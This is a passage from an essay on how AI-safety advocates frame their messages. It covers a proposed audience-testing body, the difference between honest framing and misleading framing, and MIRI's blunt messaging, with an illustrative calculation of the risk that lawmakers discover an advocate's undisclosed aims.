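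An equivalent body for AI could begin cheaply by putting questions about AI to Climate Outreach's existing groups. It would then test messages with each group and find out whom its members trust. The proposal emphasises messengers who are not AI experts, such as doctors and religious leaders, because they can reach sceptical adults who would never look for information about AI. Most tests so far have varied the message and not the messenger, so testing messengers would add something new.

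The author admits that the effects would probably be modest and that a lack of public engagement may not be what is holding AI safety back. Neutrality would also be difficult, because people worried about AI disagree about which danger is serious and whether to stop building the technology at all, whereas climate campaigners disagree about tactics but mostly want lower emissions. A body that tested only whether messages were popular could steer everyone away from MIRI's message, even if MIRI were right about the danger. It could reduce this problem by also measuring what people understood and which laws they went on to support, and by letting each camp write its own messages.

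Such a body could establish that doctors persuade one group and engineers another, but not which risk is real or whether an advocate should mention it.

### When a choice of frame misleads

Choosing a frame to suit an audience is not dishonest in itself, because every message leaves something out. An advocate can tell lenders what a faulty credit model would cost them and tell borrowers that it could lead to repeated refusals. Both messages are true and justify the same stress test, and neither audience would feel cheated if it heard what the other was told.

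A frame is misleading if it depends on a claim that the speaker doesn't believe or can't support. An advocate who promises foreign investment because it polls well, without evidence that investors care about stress tests, is doing more than choosing what to emphasize. Promises that can't all be true are also misleading. If an advocate tells each lender that a test will put it ahead of its rivals, but tells voters that every lender will have to pass, the promise to the lenders is false.

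Leaving out the speaker's real aim is a harder case. Suppose a campaigner who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI asks parents to support age limits for chatbots. If the campaigner also cares about children and thinks the limits are worthwhile, parents get the law they were promised. But if the campaigner sees the limits mainly as a way to build support for the ban, some parents might want to know that before they join the mailing list. A useful test is whether the missing fact would change the audience's decision. By that test, the campaigner needs to disclose less when asking parents to sign a petition for age limits than when asking them to donate, because the campaigner's organisation can spend donations on the ban.

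The Center for AI Safety comes close to this line when it suggests using worries about unemployment to start a conversation about humanity losing control, because both can involve losing control over one's own life. This is fair if the speaker explains the connection and the listener can reject it. It would be unfair to count everyone who worries about their job as a supporter of measures against extinction.

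MIRI presents its bluntness as honesty, and it doesn't hide its aims, but a sincere claim can still be inaccurate. MIRI's strategy treats it as a "central truth" that misaligned AI more intelligent than humans will kill everyone, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave extinction or a similar loss of power a median probability of 5%. Unlike the survey question, MIRI's claim assumes that someone builds such a system and that it is misaligned, but a listener could easily miss those conditions and hear a forecast that everyone will die. A speaker who holds MIRI's view could state it plainly and add that many experts think the danger is much smaller.

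MIRI's charge against other groups is also hard to assess, because MIRI doesn't name them or say how many of their staff privately agree with it. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely may still work on job losses because they matter too, or because a law on them could pass this year. The charge would be fair if these people denied their main concern when asked.

Audiences can often compare what advocates have told them, because campaign groups publish their strategies, staff change jobs, and some state lawmakers already share information about lobbying in private group chats. Suppose a softened message wins the support of 55 out of 100 lawmakers and a frank one wins 45, but support for the softened message falls to 30 if lawmakers discover what the advocate left out. The softened message wins more support on average only if the chance of discovery is below 40%. A 10% chance of discovery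 in each campaign becomes a 41% chance of at least one discovery over five campaigns, so an advocate who expects to lobby the same lawmakers again has more reason to be frank than one who needs their support only once.

These figures are invented, and MIRI offers no data for its claim that audiences notice manipulation. Discovery may do little harm if the two messages are compatible. It is likely to do more harm if a lawmaker has publicly defended the advocate's reasons before learning that they were not the real ones.

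An advocate who is mainly worried about extinction could disclose this to a lawmaker in two sentences: "My biggest fear is that we lose control of much more powerful systems. You don't have to share it to support this stress test, because ten lenders already depend on one model that nobody has tested." The first sentence will put off some lawmakers, but they will not learn of the advocate's fear later from an opponent.
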